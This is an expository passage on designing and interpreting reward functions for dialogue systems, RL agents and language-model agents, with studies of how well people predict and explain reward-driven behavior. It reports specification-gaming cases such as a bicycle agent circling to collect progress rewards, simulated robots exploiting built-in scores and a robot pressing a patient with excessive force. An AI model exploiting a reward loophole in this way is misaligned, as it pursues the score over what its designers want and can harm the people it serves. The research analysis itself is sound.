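In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) tested the approach on people. Their system, NJFun, was a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey that needed an activity, a place and a time of day from each caller. In 42 of its 62 states, it could choose between two actions. The choice was either between an open and a more restrictive question, or between confirming and moving on. This allowed 2⁴², or over 4 trillion, policies. The researchers had already excluded obviously silly actions by hand, such as saying goodbye at the start, which Levin's simulations had allowed.

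The reward was 1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. In the first phase, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to a version that chose at random between the permitted actions. The researchers used these calls to estimate how callers responded, calculated the best policy, and tested it in 124 calls with 21 other participants.

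| | Random choices | Calculated policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% |
| Each caller's first two tasks | 66% | 55% |
| Each caller's last four tasks | 46% | 69% |
| Caller's feedback (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 |

The overall rise in completed tasks fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but two less strict measures of success improved significantly. Callers' ratings did not change significantly, although fewer callers gave very high or very low ratings.

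The gain came entirely from people who had already made two calls. New callers may have done worse, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The reward did not take experience into account, but most of the training calls came from people with some practice, so improving their calls could raise the calculated reward more. Singh and colleagues note that the system might need retraining if most of its callers were new.

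The reward is easy to read, but its designers report that they would not have predicted the policy's complicated way of falling back on narrower questions when it had to ask again. The policy also mostly skipped confirming when confidence was high. This is odd because the reward had no penalty for extra turns, so if confirmations were perfectly reliable, skipping one could never raise the score. Perhaps the recognizer sometimes misheard the answer to a confirmation, or perhaps 311 calls were too few to estimate such small differences.

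The estimated MDP also predicted that the new policy would complete about 77% of tasks, well above the 64% it achieved. The optimizer's curse may explain part of the gap, because the program had picked the policy with the highest estimate out of trillions of policies. A much simpler policy, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, had scored as well in training as the calculated policy did in the test, but only 11 training calls happened to follow it.

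### Fixing one bad action

Paek, a researcher at Microsoft, considered whether companies could use these dialogue systems. He argued that their behavior is very sensitive to the reward, yet designers almost always set the reward by intuition. He also argued that developers who accepted the default values might later be puzzled by what the system did. Paek offered opinions rather than measurements, but researchers have since studied how people design rewards in other fields.

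His most practical objection is that an MDP's behavior is hard to repair. Suppose a customer complains that the system took a strange action several turns into a call. In a flow chart, the developer can find the rule responsible and change it. In an MDP, changing that one action may require a different reward, state space, transition model or discount factor, and any of these changes can affect other actions too.

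In the confirmation example, suppose callers are annoyed that the system confirms requests when its confidence is 0.92. The developer lowers the reward for success from 20 to 10, which reduces the threshold to 0.89 and stops those confirmations. Suppose the system can also hang up on a caller, and that asking one more question subtracts 1 from the total reward but has an 8% chance of leading to success. With the old reward, the question added 1.6 in expected reward, so the system kept trying. The new reward reduces that to 0.8, which is less than the 1 subtracted for asking, so the system hangs up.

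Paek also criticized the evidence for these systems. Researchers often trained a policy on a simulated caller and then tested it on the same one, which he called "essentially cheating". They also compared optimized policies with hand-written ones using a reward the hand-written ones had never been tuned for. He concluded that the method probably wasn't ready for commercial use but could give developers a good first draft of a policy.

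One response is to let developers keep their rules. *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (Williams, 2008) uses a hand-written program to list the actions permitted at each turn, and the POMDP picks the best of them. Williams points out that a penalty for breaking a business rule only discourages the system from breaking it, but a company may need a guarantee that the system never prints a ticket before asking where the journey starts.

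Williams tried this on a system that connected callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees. It lost 1 for each action, earned 20 for a correct transfer and lost 20 for a wrong one. With those rewards, the confirmation example gives a threshold of 0.97. But the rules allowed a transfer only after the system had tried to confirm the name, however confident it was. Someone who had read the rules could predict this without knowing the reward.

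In simulation, the POMDPs with and without rules eventually completed about the same share of calls, and both beat the existing hand-written system. The rules let the system learn from far fewer simulated calls and made the results more consistent between runs. But Williams trained and tested in the same simulation, so Paek's objection applies here too. AT&T's laboratory later installed one of the policies on its internal phone system.

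### Fitting the weights to satisfaction

A different response to Paek is to get the reward from users. PARADISE, which Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) introduced in *PARADISE*, was an early method for doing this. Callers use a system and fill in a satisfaction questionnaire. A regression then finds the weights that best predict their satisfaction from

performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

where κ measures task success, with a correction for success by chance, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns. N puts the measures on a common scale, so that the weights α and wᵢ are comparable. Walker and colleagues designed PARADISE for evaluating systems, but other researchers later used scores of this kind as rewards. Some were still using it to model satisfaction in 2026.

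The weights come from data instead of intuition, and people can still read them. But a weight that predicts satisfaction well may be a bad guide to improving it. In long calls, something has often gone wrong. If the measure of success misses some of those problems, the regression will attribute part of the dissatisfaction to length, and an agent that maximizes the fitted function may drop confirmations that were helping. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, mention that others have questioned PARADISE's theoretical validity. They add that the caller's goal is seldom known in ordinary use, so the system can't measure task success accurately.

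### Asking the caller

In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction with human subjects*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) based the reward partly on callers' own judgments of success. Over 24 days, 252 paid participants made 2,960 calls to an automated guide to restaurants and pubs in Cambridge, England. Each call had an assigned task, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television. At the end of the call, participants pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system earned 20 points if the caller pressed 1 and lost one point for each turn.

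The system began by acting at random. When an early caller asked whether a pub allowed children, it replied with the pub's phone number. After 680 calls, its ratings were about as good as those of a policy trained on a simulated caller. At around 1,500 calls, however, its ratings began to diverge from actual task completion.

| | Random policy | Learning from callers | Trained in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
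| Callers reported success | 36% | 77% | 86% |
| System fully completed the task | 18% | 54% | 64% |
| Reported success after a completed task | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Reported success after an incomplete task | 26% | 57% | 68% |

As the system improved, callers more often counted an incomplete task as a success. Gašić and colleagues suggest that failures are harder to spot when a system behaves sensibly than when it behaves irrationally.

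For the system that learned from callers, completing a task raised the chance of earning the 20 points from 57% to 94%, so completion added an average of only 7.4 points. At the rates for the policy trained in simulation, it would add 5.2. In the confirmation example, a difference of 5.2 lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.76. A reward written as "20 for success" can therefore produce the behavior a reader would expect from a reward of about 5.

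Gašić and colleagues found in simulation that wrong rewards did much more damage than misheard speech. A system that received an inaccurate reward 30% of the time learned much worse than one that misunderstood callers at random rates of up to 50%. They also retrained the system on 1,952 of the recorded calls, and then on only the 1,362 in which the caller's rating agreed with the record of whether the task was complete. The second policy did better with simulated callers, despite having less data.

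Task completion isn't a perfect measure either. Su and colleagues describe a task that counted as a failure because the caller forgot to ask for a required phone number, even though the system had answered everything the caller asked. They also suspect that paid callers worry about their pay and that ordinary callers may not want to be impolite. Using either measure as the reward is likely to introduce a specification error.

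### Learning the reward

Su and colleagues trained programs to estimate from the course of a conversation whether it had succeeded. The first was a neural network trained on simulated calls, where the caller's goal is known. After 500 calls, a dialogue policy trained on the network's estimates did about as well as one trained only on calls where the rating and the record agreed. The researchers had to collect about 850 calls to get 500 that met this condition, and they discarded the rest.

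The second program learned directly from callers. It asked for a rating only when it was unsure, and it allowed for the possibility that ratings could be wrong. In three runs of 850 calls each, it asked for 454 ratings in total. Between the 500th and 850th calls, callers reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a system that relied entirely on ratings.

When this program judged calls without asking the callers, it agreed with their ratings about 95% of the time. But most calls were successes, and it recognized only 52% of the 204 that callers had rated as failures. The dialogue manager therefore received the full success bonus for nearly half of the failures that the reward program judged on its own. The formula, which still gave 20 for success and −1 for each turn, didn't show this because the reward program now determined which calls counted as successes.

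Stefan Ultes and colleagues made user satisfaction the main reward. One reason, given in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020), is that satisfaction depends on features of the interaction that are much the same whatever the task. *Domain-Independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in simulations, this reward led to higher estimated satisfaction than a task-success reward did, with similar success rates. *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (Ultes and Maier, 2021) reports the same pattern with a more accurate estimator. These results suggest that pursuing satisfaction need not reduce task success. They are weaker evidence that people would be more satisfied, because the callers were simulated and the measure of satisfaction was itself an estimate.

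Paek suggested inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behavior of someone assumed to be acting well. He and Pieraccini later explored it with conversations between people. Other researchers had a person secretly act as the dialogue manager, working from the recognizer's error-filled output. Su and colleagues object that this is expensive and that there is no reason to think the person acts optimally, especially when the recognizer makes many errors. In ordinary conversations, people usually hear each other well and seldom need to confirm what was said, so a program that learned from them without allowing for this could infer that confirming is undesirable.

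### Rewards for language-model agents

By 2025, many task-oriented agents were language models that could talk to a customer and operate a company's software. Some of their rewards were simpler than those of the older systems. In τ-bench, a test that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent scores 1 if the company's database ends up in the correct state and its replies contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Researchers have used such pass-or-fail rewards to train agents as well as to test them.

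Such a score doesn't penalize extra turns, so an agent can confirm every detail without lowering its score. It can also change a booking without asking, as long as the change turns out to be right. A company that cares about the length of the conversation or whether the agent asks first has to measure that separately.

*CollabLLM*, which Shirley Wu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a reward closer to the old one. It is the sum of a score for completing the task, a penalty for length and another language model's rating of how well the model interacts with the user. The length penalty stops growing beyond a certain length. The reward favors short, successful conversations, but a reader can't calculate from it when the model will stop to ask a question, because that also depends on how the other model would rate the question.

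## How well do people predict behavior from a reward function?

NJFun's designers did not foresee parts of the policy that their own two-valued reward produced. Researchers have since tested how well designers, practitioners and members of the public predict behavior from a reward function, usually with agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a reward. People are often wrong, partly because reward functions that look alike can have opposite best policies, while ones that look quite different can have the same best policy.

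### A bonus for progress

Suppose a robot is three steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that learns by trial and error may wander for a long time before it first reaches the goal, so designers often add small rewards as hints, which is called reward shaping. One designer adds 1 for each step toward the goal. Another does the same but also subtracts about 1 for each step away from it. The table gives the total discounted reward for two ways of behaving.

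| | Walk to the goal | Pace back and forth forever, just short of the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hints | 9.8 | 0 |
| Bonus for steps toward the goal | 12.8 | 50.7 |
| Bonus and matching penalty | 12.8 | 3.0 |

With the bonus alone, the robot does best by stepping back and forth without ever reaching the goal, because each step forward earns the bonus again. If each step back carries a matching penalty, the robot walks to the goal, as it would with neither the bonus nor the penalty.

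The second designer's hints have a form that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved to be safe. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ(s) is minus the number of steps to the goal. The robot gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same discounted amount on leaving. Over a whole run, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only −Φ for the starting state, which is 3 here. Every policy's total reward rises by 3, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change except rescaling the rewards can make a bad policy optimal in some environment.

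Potential-based hints affect how an agent learns but not which behavior is optimal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these hints makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different estimates of each action's value. The hints therefore work like initial beliefs, although they look like any other term in the reward function. A designer's misjudgments may also do less harm with these hints than with ordinary ones. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that on a humanoid robot they sped up learning only slightly, but that changing their size did much less harm than changing the size of ordinary hints.

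In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. It earned rewards on the half of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

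The mistake is obvious once you know about the circles, but Randløv and Alstrøm found it by running the agent. We know about most famous failures of reward functions from similar stories, including the excess reversals that the developers of ACAS X removed by tuning. These stories show that people can explain a surprising policy after seeing it, but not how often they foresee one, partly because people rarely publish cases where a reward worked as expected.

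### Learning the reward from examples

Watching an agent isn't enough to identify its reward function. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, these always include a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good.

Reward functions that fit the same observed behavior can lead to different behavior in other situations. The delivery robot described earlier took the long corridor (a penalty of 4) over the short one (a penalty of 2) when its chance of getting stuck in the short one was 0.1. An observer who knows these figures can conclude only that the penalty for getting stuck is at least 20. If that chance falls to 0.05, a robot whose penalty for getting stuck is 30 switches to the short corridor, but a robot whose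 penalty is 50 does not.

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues tested how well people extrapolate from examples. They simulated a self-driving car with a reward function that weighed five things, including distance from other cars and progress toward its goal. Participants watched the car in some traffic situations. For each of six new situations, they picked which of four paths they thought the car would take and said how confident they were.

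The main experiment had 161 participants after the researchers excluded inattentive ones. The number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with how well they did (0.03). One group saw a single example that would have let a perfect reasoner rule out every reward function under consideration except the correct one. That group did significantly worse than a group whose examples the researchers chose by assuming that people confuse similar-looking paths.

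Some examples misled people. Those who saw the car speed up and merge ahead of another car, but never saw it merge behind one, tended to think it would always merge ahead. In situations where it should merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging. When Huang and colleagues added examples of every type of maneuver, participants did better than people who saw eight random examples, though the difference only just reached statistical significance.

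This tested prediction, because participants chose before learning the answer. But they never saw the reward function, so it did not test how well they could read one. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, reviewed other studies of how well people understand an agent's reward. In some, participants identified the agent's best plan. In one, they rated how helpful and intelligent a robot seemed, which doesn't measure prediction. Sanneman and Shah concluded that there was no comprehensive way to assess people's understanding.

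### Experts who wrote their own rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward function for a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and a learning algorithm and its settings.

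A simple reward, 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, describes the task exactly, but 97% of participants added hints to theirs. The best policy under the submitted reward performed the task as well as possible for 83% of rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Results like this support the approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants.

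One participant submitted these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The participant explained this as a judgment of how good each condition is, and it is reasonable as one. But the best policy is to stand by the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it earns 2.7 on the way and about 8.7 from some ten steps of eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. The total is about 2.4 over 28 steps, or less than 0.1 per step.

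Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose reward numbers by ranking how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The participants had studied Bellman's equation, which distinguishes immediate reward (R) from the expected total reward over time (V).

But not all of the 53% who failed in at least some layouts made a wrong prediction. Participants earned a bonus for how well the agent performed during training, so they could sensibly submit a reward that helped it learn quickly, even if the best policy under that reward was wrong. Booth and colleagues also calculated each best policy using the participant's own choice of discount factor, which may have caused some of the failures.

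An agent's behavior can depend as much on how it learns as on its reward function. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors, then ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. With one reward function, agents did roughly seven times better at the lower factor. So a designer who correctly works out the best policy may still be unable to predict what a learning agent will do. Few designers seem to rely on prediction. Of 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function.

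### Driving rewards and the price of a crash

Some mistakes in a reward function are easy to find without running anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 published papers on training simulated cars, ten of which it studies in detail. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

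| Check | Result or example |
| --- | --- |
| Does the reward include unsafe hints? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used hints, such as a penalty for changing lanes; none of the eight studied in detail discussed whether they were safe |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Has the agent learned a loophole? | No catastrophic ones; one car in a racing game kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
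| Is an attribute missing? | For example, passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | For example, penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Did the designers use trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Is the description incomplete? | Yes, in 9 of the 10 papers |

The third check uses the same idea as the lotteries that determine utilities. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected scores when the car completes five trips for every crash, although a reader might think that this reward puts safety first. If each trip is 1 kilometer and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 5.5 kilometers. The penalty would have to be about 1,000,000 for the expected scores to be equal at one crash every 100,000 kilometers.

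Knox and colleagues calculated how far a car must drive between crashes, on average, to score as well as a parked car under nine published rewards, and compared those distances with US crash statistics. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still match the parked car's score.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low. A car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. They also note that one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

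These results show that the designers, or at least their published rewards, got the relative value of a crash badly wrong, but not how many crashes the rewards caused. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight papers that used hints, and most of these reported measures of driving other than the reward itself. That makes it hard to tell whether a car crashed because its reward was wrong or because it had not learned to maximize that reward.

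Loopholes are harder to find in advance than a low crash penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general method for validating driving rewards and calls it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behavior in such a complex task. People may also test rewards in the wrong situations. In simulations for *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), one faulty reward caused a car to crash on a road with only two other vehicles. Testing rewards on the roads that seemed most difficult worked less well than letting a program choose the roads.

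### Which of two rewards is better?

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing how well people read reward functions. The researchers showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst game, along with video clips of 12 runs that an expert had ranked, and asked which function better matched the expert's preferences. They counted a choice as correct if agents trained on that function did better at the game.

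With only the reward functions and the ranked clips, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The researchers deliberately picked rewards with different scales and rewards that ranked conditions by how good they looked, so practitioners might do better on a more ordinary selection.

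Participants did much better when they also saw a score that Muslimani and colleagues call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. To calculate it, a program takes pairs of runs that a person has ranked and checks whether the reward function ranks them the same way. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

The score runs from −1 to 1. In the driving example, a person would probably rank a successful trip first, then staying parked, then a policy that crashes on 10% of trips, then a certain crash. The reward function gives the risky policy 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above staying parked. The two rankings match on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

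Participants chose correctly 93% of the time with this score, and 95% when they also had a chart of the rankings. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that two rewards that differ only in potential-based hints get the same score if all the runs start from the same situations. The score gave participants considerable help, though, because the "expert" ranking came from the game's true measure of success. A real expert could make mistakes, and ranking the runs takes time.

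The score also depends on which runs are in the sample. If the robot with the progress bonus never steps backward in any of them, the faulty reward could get a perfect score. People may not think to include runs that reach an optimum they didn't foresee.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see 15 pairs of runs, the score their weights gave each run, and which run in each pair an expert preferred. Six people also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four rewards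 almost never did. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the alignment score and 50 times without it.

Only two of these studies asked people to answer a question about someone else's agent before seeing the result. Huang and colleagues showed people behavior without the reward, and the 2025 study showed them rewards but asked only which of two was better. Neither asked people to read a reward function and describe what an agent that maximized it would do. The game and spacecraft experiments tested prediction indirectly, since people who submit a reward presumably expect it to work. Knox and colleagues' checks on driving rewards don't require running an agent, but they applied them to rewards that other researchers had already used. In the bicycle example and most other stories about loopholes, people explained the behavior only after seeing it.

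### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions that often produce better agents than human-written reward functions do. In a typical system, the model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several candidate rewards. A program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful reward using the results.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems and describes one round in which a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed a check for errors, but the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. A short training run may have made some rewards look worse than they were, but the system had to train the agents to identify which reward worked.

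High scores did not guarantee the intended behavior. The researchers used the systems to train simulated humanoid robots to walk and crawl, then scored the robots with the simulator's built-in rewards. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs earned similar scores by making the robots hop backward or rock in place, so the problem was at least partly the simulator's rewards. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

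Watching the robots didn't always reveal such problems. The two researchers' ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the official scores at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 for tasks that involved helping patients. The researchers suggest this is because a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing.

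## Can a planner explain its actions in terms of its reward function?

If the reward for the itch-scratching robot included a penalty for force, a program could display how much of that penalty the robot expected from each action. Researchers have written programs that explain decisions this way since the 1980s. In one experiment, explanations made people much better at noticing that a robot's weights differed from their own. These explanations help less when the agent's beliefs are wrong or when its reward omits something people care about.

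### Explaining a single choice

*A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1988) describes a program that explained medical decision trees, which are diagrams whose branches are the options and their possible outcomes. The program compared the branches of two options and looked for the differences that accounted for the gap in expected utility. It then described the most important differences in English, without formulas, probabilities or utilities.

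In the treat-or-wait problem, treating beats waiting by 0.08. On average, treatment gains 0.12 by helping sick patients (0.2 × 0.60) and loses 0.04 by harming healthy ones (0.8 × 0.05). An explanation without numbers might read, "Treatment is better because it helps sick patients far more than it harms healthy ones." This is correct and easy to follow, but a doctor who had only this sentence could not predict what the agent would recommend for the next patient. The same comparison of help and harm holds for a patient with a 0.05 probability of disease, for whom the agent would wait.

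In *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (1987), a work on choices with several attributes, David Klein asked twelve computer operators at IBM how they would deal with a print queue that was almost full, and why. The operators tended to mention only the attributes that differed between two options. For example, when Klein asked one of them why waiting for a repair was better than installing a new printer, the operator laughed and said, "cost!"

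Klein designed a program called UTIL to explain choices in a similar way. In his example, an additive function scores the options for dealing with a large file that is blocking the queue. The options include sending the file back to the user's disk and printing it at once on expensive paper. The table gives each attribute's score after weighting.

| | Send to disk | Expensive paper | Difference |
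| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Delay for the user | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Form of the output | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cost of materials | 0.20 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| Time to clear the queue | 0.20 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 |

To explain why the disk is better, the program collects the attributes in its favor, starting with the largest, until they outweigh everything against it. The cost of materials contributes 0.12, which is less than the 0.15 against the disk, so the program adds the time to clear the queue. In Klein's sample dialogue, which he wrote before building the program, the disk is better "primarily because it is of lower material cost and lower clearing time".

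This explanation omits the delay, which is the largest difference in the table. The user might want to know that they would wait an extra 32 minutes. Klein's design had a separate command, WHY NOT, that compared the chosen option with a particular alternative and gave reasons on both sides.

Klein also wanted explanations to expose mistakes in the utility function. A user who found a reason unconvincing could change the function and ask again, until the explanation made sense. Klein and Shortliffe later developed the approach in *A Framework for Explaining Decision-Theoretic Advice* (1994). *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) breaks a complicated comparison into a series of simple ones, and suggests that a person's reaction to an explanation could reveal more about their preferences. Such reactions could expose specification errors that people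 miss when they read a list of weights. But changing the function to make one explanation more convincing can also alter other choices, as in the dialogue system that began hanging up on callers after its developer lowered the reward for success.

### Adding up many possible futures

A planner's choices are harder to explain because the value of an action depends on everything that may happen afterward. Suppose the delivery robot has 20 trips to make, and on each trip through the short corridor it has a 0.1 chance of getting stuck until someone frees it. If it always took the short corridor, there would be over a million possible sequences of getting stuck and getting through. A list of them would be too long to read, and no single sequence would explain why the robot takes the long corridor.

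Averages are much easier to follow. If the robot always takes the short corridor, it can expect to pay the penalty of 2 twenty times and the penalty of 30 twice, for a total of 100. If it always takes the long corridor, it pays a penalty of 4 twenty times, for a total of 80. The same calculation works for any policy in an MDP:

V = Σ λ(s) · R(s, π(s))

Here λ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount factor, and π(s) is the action the policy takes there. An explanation can therefore report the expected number of times the agent will earn each reward without describing every route to it.

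### Minimal sufficient explanations

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, built a program that explains a planner's actions in terms of its reward function. A factored Markov decision process describes each state with separate variables, such as the courses a student has passed and the current term. In their main example, the planner recommended pairs of elective courses to computer science students at the University of Waterloo, who had three terms to pass six electives and cover three subject areas. Khan and colleagues estimated the chances of each grade from the records of 14,000 students.

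The program explains a recommendation in five steps:

1. For each value that each part of the reward can take, it finds the situations that earn that value, such as having passed six electives by the final term.
2. It calculates how often the student can expect to reach each situation after following the recommendation and then the best policy.
3. It multiplies each frequency by its reward. The resulting terms add up to the value of the recommended action.
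4. It selects terms in order of how much they help, assuming that every term it leaves out earns the lowest possible reward. It stops when the total is higher than the value of every other action.
5. It inserts the selected terms into ready-made sentences.

Suppose that passing six electives is worth 10, covering three areas is worth 4, and missing either goal is worth 0. The recommended pair of courses gives a 0.86 chance of meeting the first goal and a 0.90 chance of meeting the second, so its expected value is 8.6 + 3.6, or 12.2. If the next-best pair is worth 8, the first term is enough to show that the recommendation is best, but if that pair is worth 9, the explanation needs both terms.

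In one sample explanation, the program recommends two courses because they are likely to lead to six completed courses "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". Although the course MDP had 117.4 million states, Khan and colleagues report that the explanations for 134 of the 182 recommendations they tested needed only one term, and the other 48 needed two. In a second MDP, for prompting people with dementia as they washed their hands, no explanation needed more than six of the 19 possible terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was almost as good as the best.

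A student can't check the proof, though, because the sentence gives neither the rewards nor the values of other courses. The program uses "as high as any other action" whenever the recommended action has the highest frequency but less than twice the next highest. The next-best courses might therefore offer a 0.85 chance of finishing or only 0.45. Discounting can also make the frequencies misleading. In the handwashing problem, one explanation for a caregiver predicts that a state in which the system gives no prompt will occur "about 12.71 times". The plan covers 100 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.95 they count as only about 20, so 12.71 is a much larger share than it seems.

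The proof provides some protection against solver errors. If another action has a higher value according to the model, no set of terms can justify the recommended one, and the program will fail to find an explanation. But the program will still find an explanation if the probabilities in the model are wrong.

Khan and colleagues showed 37 students three explanations from the program and two from human advisors. Students said they could understand the program's explanation without anything more in 59% of cases, and that it gave them extra information that helped them decide in 71%. They initially disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those cases. In most of the others, they cared about something the model left out, such as their interests or career plans. When asked what they found most convincing, 57% chose both kinds of explanation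 together, 32% chose the advisors' alone and 11% chose the program's alone.

The study didn't test whether the nine changes of mind were improvements. A student who had misjudged how hard a course was may have learned something useful. Another may have given up a course that suited their career plans because the program's answer sounded authoritative.

### Splitting the reward into parts

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping the parts of the reward separate throughout the calculation. Instead of one value for each action, the agent estimates a value for each type of reward:

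Q(s, a) = Σ Qc(s, a)

Qc(s, a) is the expected total of reward type c if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but people can see what the total consists of. Suppose a robot has two routes:

| | Goal | Time | Risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A | +8 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| Route B | +8 | −1 | −5 | 2 |
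| Difference | 0 | −2 | +3 | +1 |

The robot takes route A because 3 units less risk outweighs 2 units more time. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this comparison a reward difference explanation and usually draw it as a bar chart. The numbers cover the whole journey, so they may differ from the reward for the next step.

A chart can become hard to read when there are many types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a reward for the video game Dota 2 with more than ten. They therefore define their own minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. The first is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, the rule Klein had proposed for one-off choices. The second is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary.

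In Klein's print-queue example, the first part of the explanation consists of the cost of materials and the time to clear the queue. Without the smaller of these, the advantages would total 0.12. The delay of 0.15 exceeds that, so it goes into the second part, and the user learns that the output will be late. This method usually gives shorter explanations than Khan and colleagues' method because it uses the agent's estimates for the terms it leaves out instead of assuming their worst values.

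But each bar combines a probability with a reward. The −2 for risk on route A could be a 4% chance of a crash with a penalty of 50, or a 0.4% chance of a crash with a penalty of 500, so a passenger can't tell from the chart whether the robot's penalty for crashing is large enough. Suppose the penalty is 50 and the robot estimates a 4% chance of a crash on route A, but the real chance is 8%. The risk figure should then be −4, which lowers route A's total to 1 and makes route B better, but the robot would still display −2 and take route A.

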